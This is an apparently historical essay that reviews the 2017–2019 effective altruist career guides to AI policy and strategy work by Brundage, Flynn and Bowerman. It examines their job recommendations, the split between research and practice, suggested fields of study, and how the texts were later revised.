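# Early effective altruist career guides to AI policy and strategy work, 2017–2019

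## Why effective altruists began writing AI policy career advice

Between June 2017 and January 2019, three pieces from the effective altruism movement explained how to make a career in AI policy, which is roughly deciding what society should do about artificial intelligence. The movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument, and to act on them. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Miles Brundage, 7 June 2017) covered the available jobs, what to study for them and how to get in. Carrick Flynn argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2017, that most people who wanted to help could not yet do so directly. Niel Bowerman argued in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (January 2019) that many Americans should prepare for policy careers in and around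 their federal government.

Brundage and Bowerman wrote for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist nonprofit that researches careers and advises people on them. It is named for the rough number of hours in a working life. In 2017 it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and already had a large readership. Its general career guide, relaunched in the summer of 2016, drew over 100,000 views in a week, according to the EA Newsletter (2016). The AI policy guide was for a narrower audience. *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* (80,000 Hours, 2017) announced it on 20 June as something for people "quite involved" in the movement. So Brundage gives the case for worrying about AI only a short paragraph and a link, and he takes for granted a particular way of comparing careers.

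### How 80,000 Hours compares careers

80,000 Hours compares problems as well as jobs. A problem ranks high if it is large (scale), if few people and little money go to it (neglectedness), and if more effort would do much to solve it (tractability, or "solvability" in the organisation's own tables). Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, since the first few researchers in a field can make the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones for those who join later.

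When comparing jobs, effective altruists also consider personal fit and career capital. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a particular job. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that put someone in a better position to have an impact later. A job that does little good now may still be worth taking for the career capital it builds.

These ideas combine in a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a charity job would reliably do 20 units of good, while a government career has a 5% chance of leading to a post where the same person could do 1,000 units and otherwise does none. The government career is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units in expectation, so it is the better choice by this measure, even though it has a 95% chance of doing no good. If the true chance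 of reaching the post is 1%, the career's expected value falls to 10 units and the charity job is better. Personal fit and career capital mostly affect that probability. Someone with a law degree from a good school and friends in Congress is more likely to reach the post.

The method can justify long shots, and its results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The advice on AI policy shows both features. The original 2019 summary, which 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called US AI policy a "high-risk, high-reward career option" and recommended it anyway, because in some scenarios the work would matter enormously.

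### The field in early 2017

Before the guides, 80,000 Hours published a problem profile on AI, an article assessing how pressing the problem was. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, wrote it, and the early 2017 version reflects what the movement then believed. He gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, based on an estimate that the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century was between 1 and 10%. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, as fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on making AI safe. Spending on that work was expected to reach about $9 million in 2017 (rounded to $10 million in the profile's summary table), up from $3 million in 2015, while biomedical research received 26,000 times as much. The score for solvability was only 4 out of 8, because he guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%.

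That last figure means 1% of the risk, not one percentage point, so a 5% chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.95%. On these numbers, spending roughly another $10 million a year would reduce a very large danger by a very small amount. Whether that is worth the money depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and whether the guess of 1% is close to right.

The evidence behind the estimates was thin. For the timing of advanced AI, the profile cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them gave better than even odds that machines could do most human professions by 2050. Most of the advisers 80,000 Hours named for the profile, including Brundage, already worked on the problem or gave money to it. Wiblin did set out opposing views, including the objection that work now might be wasted if human-level AI was centuries away. He replied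 that expert surveys put the chance of it arriving within 10 to 20 years at perhaps 10%, and that people buy fire insurance without being certain of a fire. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks early work would not help, and Wiblin admitted in the profile that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The profile also said that the field had a surplus of funding but too few researchers, a shortage that a careers charity can help with. 80,000 Hours already had a career review for technical safety research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But the suggested test for that path was whether one could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similar quantitative subject, and few readers could. According to the profile, policy research almost never required that level of technical skill.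 Yet policy had only a section within the profile, a few lists of institutions and some tips from one researcher in the field.

Brundage gave this imbalance as the reason for writing his guide. He argued that policy was just as important as technical research, but had become relatively more neglected as technical research grew dramatically. Even if the technical problem were solved, countries racing each other to build powerful systems could still cause a disaster. He also gave three reasons to act soon: solutions may take a long time to put into effect, some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched, and nobody could rule out a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

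A more practical reason was that much of the latest thinking was not yet public. Wiblin made this point in June 2017 when he interviewed Brundage for the first episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), and Brundage agreed. Some of it was in shared documents that only insiders saw, and he knew of no single text to give newcomers, comparable to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the safety problem. He hoped the guide would partly fill the gap. Brundage had himself moved from energy policy in Washington to AI policy, and was finishing a doctorate on the social side of science and technology.

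### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Brundage was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom had founded at Oxford University. FHI operated from 2005 to 2024 (Sandberg 2024) and was always small. By Wiblin's account, it grew from 5 to 16 staff between 2011 and 2015. But his profile listed it first among the likely centres of long-term policy research, followed by Allan Dafoe's work on the global politics of AI at Yale, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute in London, and two centres at Cambridge. Many better-known think tanks also worked on AI, but mainly on driverless cars, employment and autonomous weapons.

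The guide was recruiting people into a field at an early stage, whose members could not yet say what governments should do. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), an FHI paper, examined what a good policy for very advanced AI would have to achieve. Brundage praised it in his interview with Wiblin but said that the field was still at the level of high principles and had nothing "super actionable". He compared the field to technical safety a few years before, when people had named the problem and had some vocabulary for it, but no concrete research agenda. He wanted to see more proposals such as a bargain among AI developers, in which anyone who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power would have to accept safety monitoring. He offered this as an illustration and said it was not worked out.

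Flynn and Brundage both worked at FHI, and Bowerman had been its assistant director. Brundage's acknowledgments thank Flynn, Bowerman, Dafoe and Wiblin for comments on drafts. These connections help explain why the advice is so consistent in its vocabulary and concerns. They also make agreement between the texts weaker evidence than agreement between three people who had never met.

### What the guide meant by AI policy

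The guide defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". The definition uses "societal" rather than "governmental" because companies and other bodies also make decisions that amount to policy. Under this definition, someone at DeepMind who drafts rules for releasing a new system works in AI policy as much as a civil servant does. "Analysis and practice" covers both the people who work out what the policy should be and those who carry it out.

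AI strategy is the study of the largest questions within AI policy. Brundage's examples are whether few or many actors should control advanced AI, and which research problems should come first. He introduces strategy as a separate category but mostly treats it as part of long-term policy.

In the guide, short-term AI policy covers issues that society already faces, such as liability for driverless car crashes, relatively small-scale job losses, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy covers issues that arise only when AI is much more advanced, or that become much more serious then, especially if progress is fast. The guide's examples are accidents with systems at or above human level and the instability such systems might cause between states.

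Despite their names, the two categories are defined by how capable AI systems are, so the "long-term" issues will come early if capable systems do. Brundage calls the distinction "not very solid" and notes that supposedly long-term issues might arise sooner than many expect, while the most severe economic effects might come later than the safety problems. He keeps it as a useful first approximation, given the common view in 2017 that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term.

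The guide's argument about priorities also relies heavily on the distinction between short-term and long-term work. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems, so long-term work was more neglected and also had higher stakes. He still saw reasons to do short-term work. It gives people experience, some of its methods may apply to later problems, and they can be more certain that the problem is real. He told Wiblin that in his own research he tried to work on issues that span different time horizons, such as security, where AI was already used to detect cyber threats and might later bring very different risks.

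### How the texts survive

Flynn's post is available on the Effective Altruism Forum and, as *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, on the discussion site LessWrong. The other two texts have changed since they first appeared, so their current versions may not reflect what people advised at the time.

The online copy of Brundage's guide now opens with a warning that it is probably out of date, and it includes material added after June 2017. It links to Bowerman's 2019 article, and its reading list includes Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, and a forum post from 2022. Its list of places for long-term policy research begins with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of FHI, and omits FHI itself, although the byline still puts Brundage there. Presumably an editor replaced FHI with GovAI. The copy also retains old sentences, such as the remark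 that OpenAI did not exist two years ago.

Several passages in the guide are nearly identical to ones in the profile from a few months earlier, so their wording can safely be dated to 2017. They include the warning that loose talk of strategic advantage could make an arms race more likely, and the statement that people who implement policy need stronger social skills than researchers do. The podcast interview confirms some of the guide's other points, though not its phrasing.

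Bowerman's article has changed more openly. 80,000 Hours' archive of articles on the subject dates it to January 2019 and its last update to July 2023, and the revised text is online as 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). The forum announcement of the original preserves the old opening and summary, so the two versions can be compared. The original said there "is room for hundreds of people" in the field, which the revision changed to "potentially room". The revision also changed "a chance" that the career would have little social impact to "a significant chance". It no longer tells foreigners that some of the best US posts would be closed to them, only that such posts may be much harder to get. Another extract from the earlier text, on the donor website Giving Compass, names DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading AI labs, to which the revision adds Anthropic.

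The date on a copy is therefore weak evidence of when its text was written. One online bibliography lists Bowerman's article under 2019 but prints the 2023 summary beneath it. It is safer to treat a passage in Brundage's guide as original if nothing in it points to a later year, and to trust it more if the profile also contains it. For Bowerman's article, only the wording in the announcement and the Giving Compass extract can safely be dated to 2019. A figure or argument that appears only in the online copy should be attributed to the 2023 revision, though it may well come from the first version.

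## The June 2017 guide: which jobs it recommended and how it split research from practice

Brundage had already done several of the jobs his guide describes. He took a degree in political science and worked at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced research, according to *Miles Brundage*, a biography on the website of the think tank IFP. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired him in 2016 as a policy research fellow. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reports that he built a game-theoretic model of openness in AI (how freely developers share their research and code), helped to organise a workshop on people who might misuse AI, and met policymakers at the European Commission in Brussels. He later led policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to check the most advanced AI systems, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI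 policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with long-term issues, but he gave no count to support this, so it is best treated as an insider's impression. If he was right, most of the jobs a newcomer could find in 2017 concerned driverless cars, drones and other near-term matters. That helps explain why he hoped people would end up in long-term work but expected many of them to start elsewhere.

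### Four roles

Brundage named four roles: direct research, work within governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. Researchers analyse how AI might develop, assess proposed solutions and suggest new ones. People in government gather the views of interested groups, negotiate with other officials over what is feasible, and carry out what is agreed. People in companies can do some of the same work. Advocates raise awareness of problems and support people arguing for good solutions. Recruiters explain the options to newcomers, put job seekers in touch with employers and persuade people that the subject matters. Although the guide itself aimed to recruit people, Brundage wrote little about recruitment or advocacy and referred readers to a separate 80,000 Hours article on promoting effective altruism.

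He ranked research above advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to advocate. A campaigner in 2017 could tell a minister that a race to build powerful AI would be dangerous, but had no worked-out treaty or law to propose. Brundage made a similar point to Wiblin about the Asilomar principles, a set of aims for AI from a conference in California earlier that year. He thought agreeing that arms races were bad was a good step, but said it was not clear what any individual could do to stop one.

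This ranking depended on the state of the field, and Brundage expected it to change. If the best solution needed the support of many groups, advocacy might become critical. For now, he advised people with research experience to strongly consider research. When Wiblin asked whether people might do better to improve governments or forecasting in general, Brundage admitted to a "slight bias" towards direct work on AI and told listeners to discount it, because he wanted more help with the problems he was working on.

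### The researcher track

Most of the guide's job advice covers two tracks, research and practice, and Brundage divided each into short-term and long-term work. The research track is for people who want to become experts and produce new ideas about what AI policy should be. One of his sample questions is how soon AI will find software flaws more cheaply than human hackers can, and whether institutions holding sensitive data should then get subsidies for the computing power to defend themselves. Researchers could also study past agreements on landmines and chemical weapons for lessons about autonomous weapons. For more advanced systems, the questions include which agreements between AI developers would be enforceable and when it would be legitimate to deploy a risky system.

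An appendix discusses openness, the subject of Brundage's own model. Publishing research can speed up science and make it less likely that a single group controls the technology, but it can also help people who would misuse AI, and it may encourage a race. A researcher would compare particular versions of openness, such as publishing papers but not source code, and ask whether the right version depends on how advanced a system is. The results could be useful quite directly, because a developer with clear principles could commit to the beneficial kinds of openness without seeming to promise the dangerous kinds.

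Brundage ranked short-term research lower, but he thought many people would need it, or at least find it useful, for building the skills and credibility to work on long-term questions. They could also use their position to connect researchers working on near-term problems with those working on long-term ones.

The employers he suggested for both tracks are below, as they appear in the current online copy.

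| | Short-term issues | Long-term issues |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Oxford and other universities; think tanks and nonprofits such as Brookings, RAND, the Center for a New American Security, Data & Society, Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute; McKinsey; Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Baidu, Tencent and Amazon; the Federal Aviation Administration, for drones; professional and industry bodies such as the IEEE and the Partnership on AI | GovAI; two Cambridge centres, on existential risk and on the future of intelligence; DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; the Center for a New American Security; Harvard's Belfer Center; possibly US defence and intelligence research agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) |
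| **Practice** | The US National Security Council, the Pentagon's policy office, the Department of Labor and the Domestic Policy Council; national legislatures; state and local governments; UN disarmament bodies; the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI | Cabinets, the National Security Council, OSTP and the US Congress; the United Nations; the European Commission; the most important AI companies |

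Brundage's list for long-term research, which he called "nearly comprehensive", had only eight entries, not counting the possible government posts. Some names, such as GovAI, may have been added later, but DeepMind, OpenAI and the Cambridge centres were almost certainly there in 2017, since Wiblin's profile also included them. The online copy recommends only certain teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, mainly those working on safety, security and policy, though that restriction may also have been added later.

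Brundage advised people with a choice of employers to work close to technical experts, so that their research would stay tied to ways AI might plausibly develop. He also advised them to look for some freedom to set their own aims and influence the organisation, rather than a narrow post. Because experts disagreed so much about the future of AI, he thought it more useful to understand the range of plausible scenarios than to settle on any one forecast, including one from the experts they worked with.

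The podcast is more informative about what policy researchers did inside AI companies. Brundage told Wiblin that their work was fairly similar to his own at Oxford. They thought about problems and tried to develop solutions, but had the advantage of seeing which problems were coming up in existing systems. He also thought that Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind had done a lot to draw attention to AI safety. When asked for a vacancy he wished someone would fill, he named a policy researcher position at DeepMind.

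There were few such vacancies, and Wiblin said he fairly often met very able people who wanted to enter the field but had hardly anywhere to apply. Nine days after the guide came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed new AI safety openings at FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a fellowship at the University of California, Los Angeles, for studying AI's large-scale consequences. Given the shortage, Brundage advised applying widely and, if necessary, working in a neighbouring area for a while. He mentioned academic posts on AI and policy, and jobs in technology companies that dealt with policy but not specifically with AI.

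He expected the job market to improve because it had improved in technical safety research. About three years earlier, he said, the fear that there would be no jobs had put some graduate students off that field, but by 2017 top laboratories were hiring. This was a single precedent, and he predicted only "a little bit of slackening" in the competition for policy jobs. Even that may have been too hopeful for beginners. The field had grown by 2024, but *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (Brundage, 2024) described a shortage of senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, alongside a large number of applicants for each junior post. His evidence was anecdotal, though by then he was managing a team at OpenAI and giving careers advice several times a week.

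### The practitioner track

Practitioners put policy into effect, and Brundage considered their positions "hugely influential". He wanted people who understood the issues to fill them, and he thought practitioners needed stronger social skills than researchers. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who also funded AI research, answered questions in an appendix to the guide. He said that being good at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers. Neither argued the point at length, but it follows from the description of the work. An official who has to get a rule adopted usually has to persuade another department to accept it, which a researcher doesn't need to do to write a good paper.

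In the short term, a practitioner might work on a government's position on autonomous weapons, or on policy for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Brundage's suggestions for long-term work were broader, including the executive and legislative branches of prominent countries, because the right employer would depend on policies that nobody had yet proposed. His most specific suggestion was that working as an analyst for a relevant committee of the US Congress, such as the House science committee, might be particularly useful.

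Wiblin asked what anyone could usefully do in such a place. Brundage compared it with a job in an AI company, where a person would learn what was technically practical. In Congress or a political party, he said, they would learn what was politically practical and have some chance of influencing events. Members of Congress had just set up a caucus on AI, focused particularly on the future of work, and he expected groups like that to discuss longer-term questions eventually. He also pointed to the government's power to bring people together. In 2016 OSTP had held four workshops for experts on law, economics, AI technology and safety, and used them to write a report that shaped the discussion.

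Wiblin worried that someone might have a successful career in government and still end up on a committee with no say over AI. Brundage replied that no single job would lock a person in, and that a practitioner should leave a committee that was becoming less relevant. This is sensible, but it assumes that people can tell which institutions are becoming relevant and can get a job there in time. In June 2017 Brundage himself could not tell whether OSTP, which he would otherwise have recommended, would be relevant, because the Trump administration had not yet nominated a director for it and nobody knew what the administration planned to do about AI.

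The interview also covered the armed forces and diplomacy, which the guide covers only briefly. Brundage thought senior military and intelligence jobs in policy or strategy were worth considering, and operational ones less so. He would not recommend such jobs to everyone, but he thought that even someone who changed nothing from the inside might learn how the system worked and whom to approach later from outside. He was keener on arms control, including work at the State Department, because the people then working on AI safety and policy were not strong in it. He worried that one person might have little effect at any of these employers because they were very large bureaucracies.

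He was also unsure whether governments should take the lead on advanced AI. He told Wiblin that they would clearly benefit from having their own experts, who could deal with a crisis or think carefully about jobs. But a government that came to see AI as a matter of national security might try to get ahead of its rivals. He wanted researchers to develop a more collaborative proposal before anyone rushed into such a race. This is another reason he put research first. It also makes the practitioner's job harder, because a practitioner has to gain influence in an institution without encouraging it to race.

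### Why practice could wait

Brundage thought it would probably be years before long-term practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical. Until then, people without clear credentials in long-term issues might do better to spend a few years gaining knowledge and experience than to aim straight for the best possible organisation. He told future practitioners to build career capital, seek steadily higher and more relevant positions, and be ready to change agencies when the political climate changed. A senior official or executive would have more say over policy once AI had matured. He saw small companies and local governments as places to learn, except for unusually promising startups and jurisdictions like California, whose laws other states might copy.

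Some of this is hard to reconcile with Brundage's reasons for urgency. If solutions take a long time to put into effect, that seems a reason to start practice early. The two positions are compatible if that time includes preparation, since someone who became a junior congressional analyst in 2017 might be senior by the time researchers had a proposal worth adopting. A sudden advance in AI is a bigger problem for the plan. Had one come in 2018, the people who followed his advice would have been junior staff with no agreed policy to carry out. Brundage listed sudden advances among his reasons to hurry but did not discuss how they would affect the order of research and practice. A reader who took that possibility very seriously would have had some reason to prefer a job already close to the decisions, even a less suitable one.

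Politicians also began to act before the research was done. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating system, and the same day three of its policy staff, including Brundage, recorded an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, said that politicians now saw AI as something they should legislate about, and cited a US senator's bill against the malicious use of synthetic images. This was a short-term issue in the guide's terms, so it does not refute the forecast about long-term practice. But it suggests that views and interests were starting to form less than two years after the guide appeared, and Brundage had wanted some questions settled before they formed.

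### The risk of doing harm

Brundage also warned that people can accidentally do more harm than good. For example, someone who promotes the idea that machine intelligence can give a country an advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about the importance of cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Someone who produces poor analysis or sensationalizes the problem could discredit the whole field. He advised caution and detailed discussion with experts.

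Brundage put this warning under long-term practice, but both examples concern things people write and say, so they apply to researchers and advocates at least as much as to officials. The arms race example is also hard to act on. When asked in the appendix for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, Beckstead suggested the idea that very fast progress might give someone, or some AI system, a decisive strategic advantage. Newcomers could therefore do damage by carelessly spreading an idea that he considered perhaps the most important in the field, yet they could hardly avoid discussing it. Brundage asked them to discuss cooperation along with it and left them to judge how much was enough.

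Wiblin pressed him on this in the interview, adding that badly designed regulation could do harm overall, and asked whether people should hold back until they had mastered the subject. Brundage agreed that alarmism could discredit a person or a cause. But he said newspapers would print pictures of the Terminator whatever anyone did, and that it was also risky for people with something to contribute to stay out. As a middle course, he recommended that newcomers compare their beliefs with surveys of experts, talk to others in the field, gain confidence gradually and stay modest about subjects they know little about.

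This advice is reasonable for someone writing a first paper, but less helpful to a practitioner, who may have to advise a minister next week on a subject nobody has mastered. The guide's main recommendation on career capital was to "dive in headfirst", which fits the warning only if diving in means studying and talking to people before trying to influence anything.

### Jobs that fall between research and practice

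Brundage wrote that one person could do both research and practice, contributing some ideas and putting some solutions into effect. He also wrote that research could take place in government and industry as well as in universities and nonprofits, so the distinction was meant to describe the type of work rather than the employer. He added that fundamentally new ideas did not usually come from governments, at least on long-term questions.

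The line between research and practice is less clear for an ordinary policy analyst. Suppose a civil servant in a transport ministry has to write a paper on who should pay when a driverless car crashes. She reads the academic literature, compares other countries' rules, consults insurers and carmakers, and recommends a policy. Most of her day looks like research, but Brundage defines the researcher's job as pushing the frontier of the subject, which she isn't doing. She isn't implementing anything yet either, though he lists her consulting, and the negotiating that follows, under government work. He also lists congressional committee analyst under practice, so he would probably put her there too.

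OSTP is harder to place. The guide lists it, like the leading AI companies, under both long-term research and long-term practice. An employer can offer both kinds of job, but in a company even a single job may be difficult to classify. As a researcher at FHI, Brundage had modelled openness in AI. By February 2019 he was at OpenAI, explaining in the interview with 80,000 Hours why the company would not release GPT-2 in full. He called it "our decision" and said the aim was to establish a norm that AI laboratories consider misuse before publishing and say openly that they have done so. He was working on much the same question in both places, but at OpenAI the answer became company policy the same day.

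Clark's job in 2019 did not fit either track well. He called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He thought that usually a lobbyist who understood politics consulted someone at headquarters who understood the technology, and that this left both less informed than they could be. Under the 2017 guide's categories, his work would count partly as advocacy, which Brundage had covered in a few sentences.

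In 2024 Brundage revised his scheme, dividing the work into research, implementation and engagement. Engagement would include much of what Clark did. Flynn had already proposed a different three-way division in September 2017. Brundage added that his three categories often mix. For example, a trust and safety team at an AI company might do a lot of implementation with some research and engagement. In the same article he called his old career advice document, presumably this guide, "basically obsolete" because so many employers and jobs had appeared since he wrote it.

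He had given up the other distinction, between short-term and long-term issues, sooner. In the 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped spread it in an 80,000 Hours article. He now thought that near-term and distant problems plausibly involved the same companies and governments, and possibly the same policy steps, such as setting up connections between AI laboratories. He also saw growing evidence that AI would advance gradually, whereas the sharp distinction had relied on the view that AI would hardly matter until it suddenly mattered enormously.

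A different comparison in the 2024 article is more useful for the analyst in the transport ministry. Brundage grouped government with industry, and universities with nonprofits and think tanks. People in government and industry are closer to decisions and have better information, but they usually have less freedom to choose their subjects and find it harder to publish what they learn. By that standard, her job is more like a company analyst's than a professor's, however much she reads. Her paper has to be ready when the minister needs it, and it will have little effect unless her colleagues accept it. Beckstead's remark about office politics applies to her, and she would do well to follow the guide's advice for practitioners.

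## The June 2017 guide: what to study and how to test one's fit

Brundage advised people on both tracks to become familiar with many disciplines, because AI policy borrowed from many other fields, and to gain deep expertise in at least one. He told Wiblin that nobody could be an expert in everything, but someone who knew a little about each subject could work well with people who had complementary skills. He expected newcomers to struggle most with the subjects they had never studied, so a programmer should learn about policy and a policy analyst should learn about AI.

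### The fields on the list

AI comes first on Brundage's list. Someone who knows the technology and the industry can separate hype from reality and think sensibly about where the field might go. Political science and public policy explain what national and international institutions do and what limits them. Political scientists had also studied nuclear arms races and international cyber-conflict, which Brundage thought similar in some ways to the problems of long-term AI policy. He singled out science and technology policy, a sub-field with many past cases to learn from.

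Many people in AI policy had trained in law. Brundage considered law useful for detailed questions, whereas political science tends to be more abstract. In negotiations over autonomous weapons, for example, a political scientist might study whether rival states would accept any limit, while a lawyer might work out which weapons an agreement should cover and what existing treaties already forbid. Lawyers also know which legal tools can influence how companies develop and use AI.

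Economics was essential for thinking about the future of work, and it also offered game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two companies would both prefer to test a powerful system thoroughly, but each fears that the other will release first. Game theory can help identify what would make caution the better choice for both. In his interview with Wiblin, Brundage cited an FHI paper that models such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. He thought it presented a stark version of the race, and that there was more reason for optimism than its assumptions allowed.

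The other social sciences have smaller roles. Science and technology studies, close to the subject of Brundage's doctorate, examines how scientists and engineers make decisions. Sociology and anthropology help explain AI's social and economic effects, psychology how people interact with AI systems and robots, and media studies public attitudes. Philosophers can frame policy questions rigorously, and ethics bears directly on which futures are preferable. Bostrom and Toby Ord, both at Oxford, had come to AI policy from philosophy.

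Security and intelligence studies is the only subject on the list for which Brundage noted a shortage of people. He wrote that experts in the field, and people who had worked in national security, were under-represented in AI policy. He considered the area particularly critical because he expected armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI much more. By the movement's usual reasoning about neglectedness, a student who could choose freely should have seriously considered security studies. Brundage did not say so, and he based the choice of subject on the student's strengths and the quality of the courses available.

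This list is so broad that it excludes almost nobody. Brundage told Wiblin that people at FHI were in, or would soon start, programmes as different as machine learning, cybersecurity and zoology. He offered no evidence that people from the listed fields did better work than others, and in 2017 there could hardly have been any, because so few people had spent long working on long-term AI policy. Seventeen people commented on drafts of the guide, and many of them worked on AI or AI policy, so the list reflects how people in the field saw it. That makes it useful for deciding what to read next, but much less useful for choosing a degree.

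### How much AI to know

Brundage's rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week to follow developments, learn the terminology and tell real AI news from fake. At two hours a paper, that is roughly 300 hours a year. Beginners could start with an online course, such as Andrew Ng's, and with *Import AI*, Jack Clark's newsletter. The minimum goal was "interactional expertise", which Brundage explained as being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even if one couldn't write a novel research paper.

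The term comes from the sociology of science. Harry Collins of Cardiff University spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. By the late 1990s he could discuss their work with them fluently and technically, though he had never built apparatus or done the calculations. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) he contrasts this ability with contributory expertise, the expertise of people who do the work themselves.

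Collins's research supports Brundage's choice of goal. Collins sat in on meetings, some at the US National Science Foundation, where people made technical decisions about gravitational-wave research. They did no experiments or calculations there, but talked and at most reported what others had calculated. Managers of large projects and reviewers of scientific papers also have to judge work they don't do themselves. Much of AI policy is like this, so it makes sense to ask for fluency rather than the ability to publish in machine learning.

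The weekly reading is harder to defend. Collins calls what outsiders learn from persevering with professional journals "primary source knowledge", and he does not count it as interactional expertise. Specialists ignore some published papers, and an outsider cannot tell which ones by reading them. Brundage hoped that reading papers would teach people, among other things, to distinguish good work from bad. According to Collins, they would learn this by spending time with researchers, and he warns that the process is long and hard.

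Collins needed nearly ten years of immersion to pass an "imitation game", a variant of the Turing test in which judges compare written answers from a real specialist and a pretender. Even then, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove stylistic clues, as Collins and Evans report in *Expertise revisited I* (2016). They also warn that a clear explanation of science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. This is a risk for anyone who learns about AI mainly from a good newsletter.

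Brundage asked for much less than this, only that people could manage casual conversation. He also advised going to AI conferences and talking to researchers, which is how Collins would expect them to learn. His use of "interactional expertise" is closer to its first published definition, which Collins and Evans quote from their 2002 paper, of enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis. They now suggest that people who claim interactional expertise imagine taking the imitation game and ask which kinds of question would defeat them. A policy analyst could do the same after talking with an AI researcher, and would probably learn more than from counting papers.

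Brundage set a lower bar when he spoke to Wiblin, saying he was not sure that a useful contribution required any specific level of technical understanding. He said someone without a technical background could study how authoritarian states might use AI by reading about surveillance and coercion. He added that much greater technical skill would also be useful, and that he would like people with very strong technical skills to work on the game theory of arms races. His comments are compatible with the guide if interactional expertise was a goal for a whole career rather than a condition of entry, but the guide doesn't make this clear.

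### Contacts, experience and degrees

Most of Brundage's practical advice on career capital was about meeting people, partly because employers did not advertise every job. He suggested contacting people in the field and telling organisations of one's interest even when they had no vacancy. He also advised applying for important posts as soon as they opened, provided one had a back-up plan, because the talent pool was so small that someone might rise very quickly.

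He told Wiblin that anyone who could pay for the ticket and the trip could attend the large AI conferences. Some had sessions on policy, and the machine learning conference NIPS had held a symposium on AI and the law in 2016. FHI often received visitors who just wanted to learn about its work.

Brundage wrote that there was "no substitute" for experience working in or around a government or a company. People learn on the job what books don't record, such as who the key people are and which proposals are politically impossible. He recommended internships in the White House, Congress, a federal agency, a state or local government, an advocacy group or a company's policy department. Political campaigns could teach speech writing and coalition building. He added that a strategy job at a large technology firm would be very useful, even if it didn't involve AI at first.

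He named four schemes for Americans. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fellowships place people with technical backgrounds, typically recent PhDs, in Congress and the executive branch. The others were the Presidential Management Fellowship, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the White House Fellows. He suggested that people in Britain work as an assistant to a member of parliament, join the business department, or enter the Civil Service Fast Stream, a training scheme mainly for graduates. He named no schemes for other countries. He had heard many good things about the AAAS fellowships, but told Wiblin that they would not necessarily put anyone in the right place to solve AI policy problems within a few months.

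Brundage suggested that undergraduates consider a double major, combining computer science with political science, public policy or economics. He was less definite about postgraduate study. An advanced degree made more jobs available, and universities often required one for certain posts and pay grades regardless of an applicant's ability. But it took years that a person could spend on useful work, and he mentioned part-time study as a possible compromise. He did not discuss how much promotion in Washington depends on an elite degree, a question Bowerman took up in 2019.

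### Moving from AI to policy, or from policy to AI

Brundage described two typical ways into the field. An AI researcher could move into policy, preferably by finding a collaborator or team with policy expertise and learning from them while contributing technical knowledge. He recommended surveying the whole range of policy issues before choosing one. Someone working in another area of policy could move to AI, as Brundage himself had done. They would learn the main issues, find a focus, and build solid technical foundations through online courses, university classes or even a master's degree in AI.

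He called the move from AI to policy "particularly exciting", partly because few people with strong technical backgrounds worked in policy. He also thought a researcher might sometimes influence AI more by changing what a company or government did than by completing another technical project. For example, someone who persuades several laboratories to test their systems in a certain way affects far more research than one person could do alone.

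A rare skill is valuable only where someone needs it. Governments did need AI expertise, if Brundage was right that they would benefit from having their own experts. But a good AI researcher may not be good at policy work, which involves negotiating and writing for people who don't share one's background. Brundage's advice to begin with a collaborator would let researchers find out whether they are good at it before giving up a technical career.

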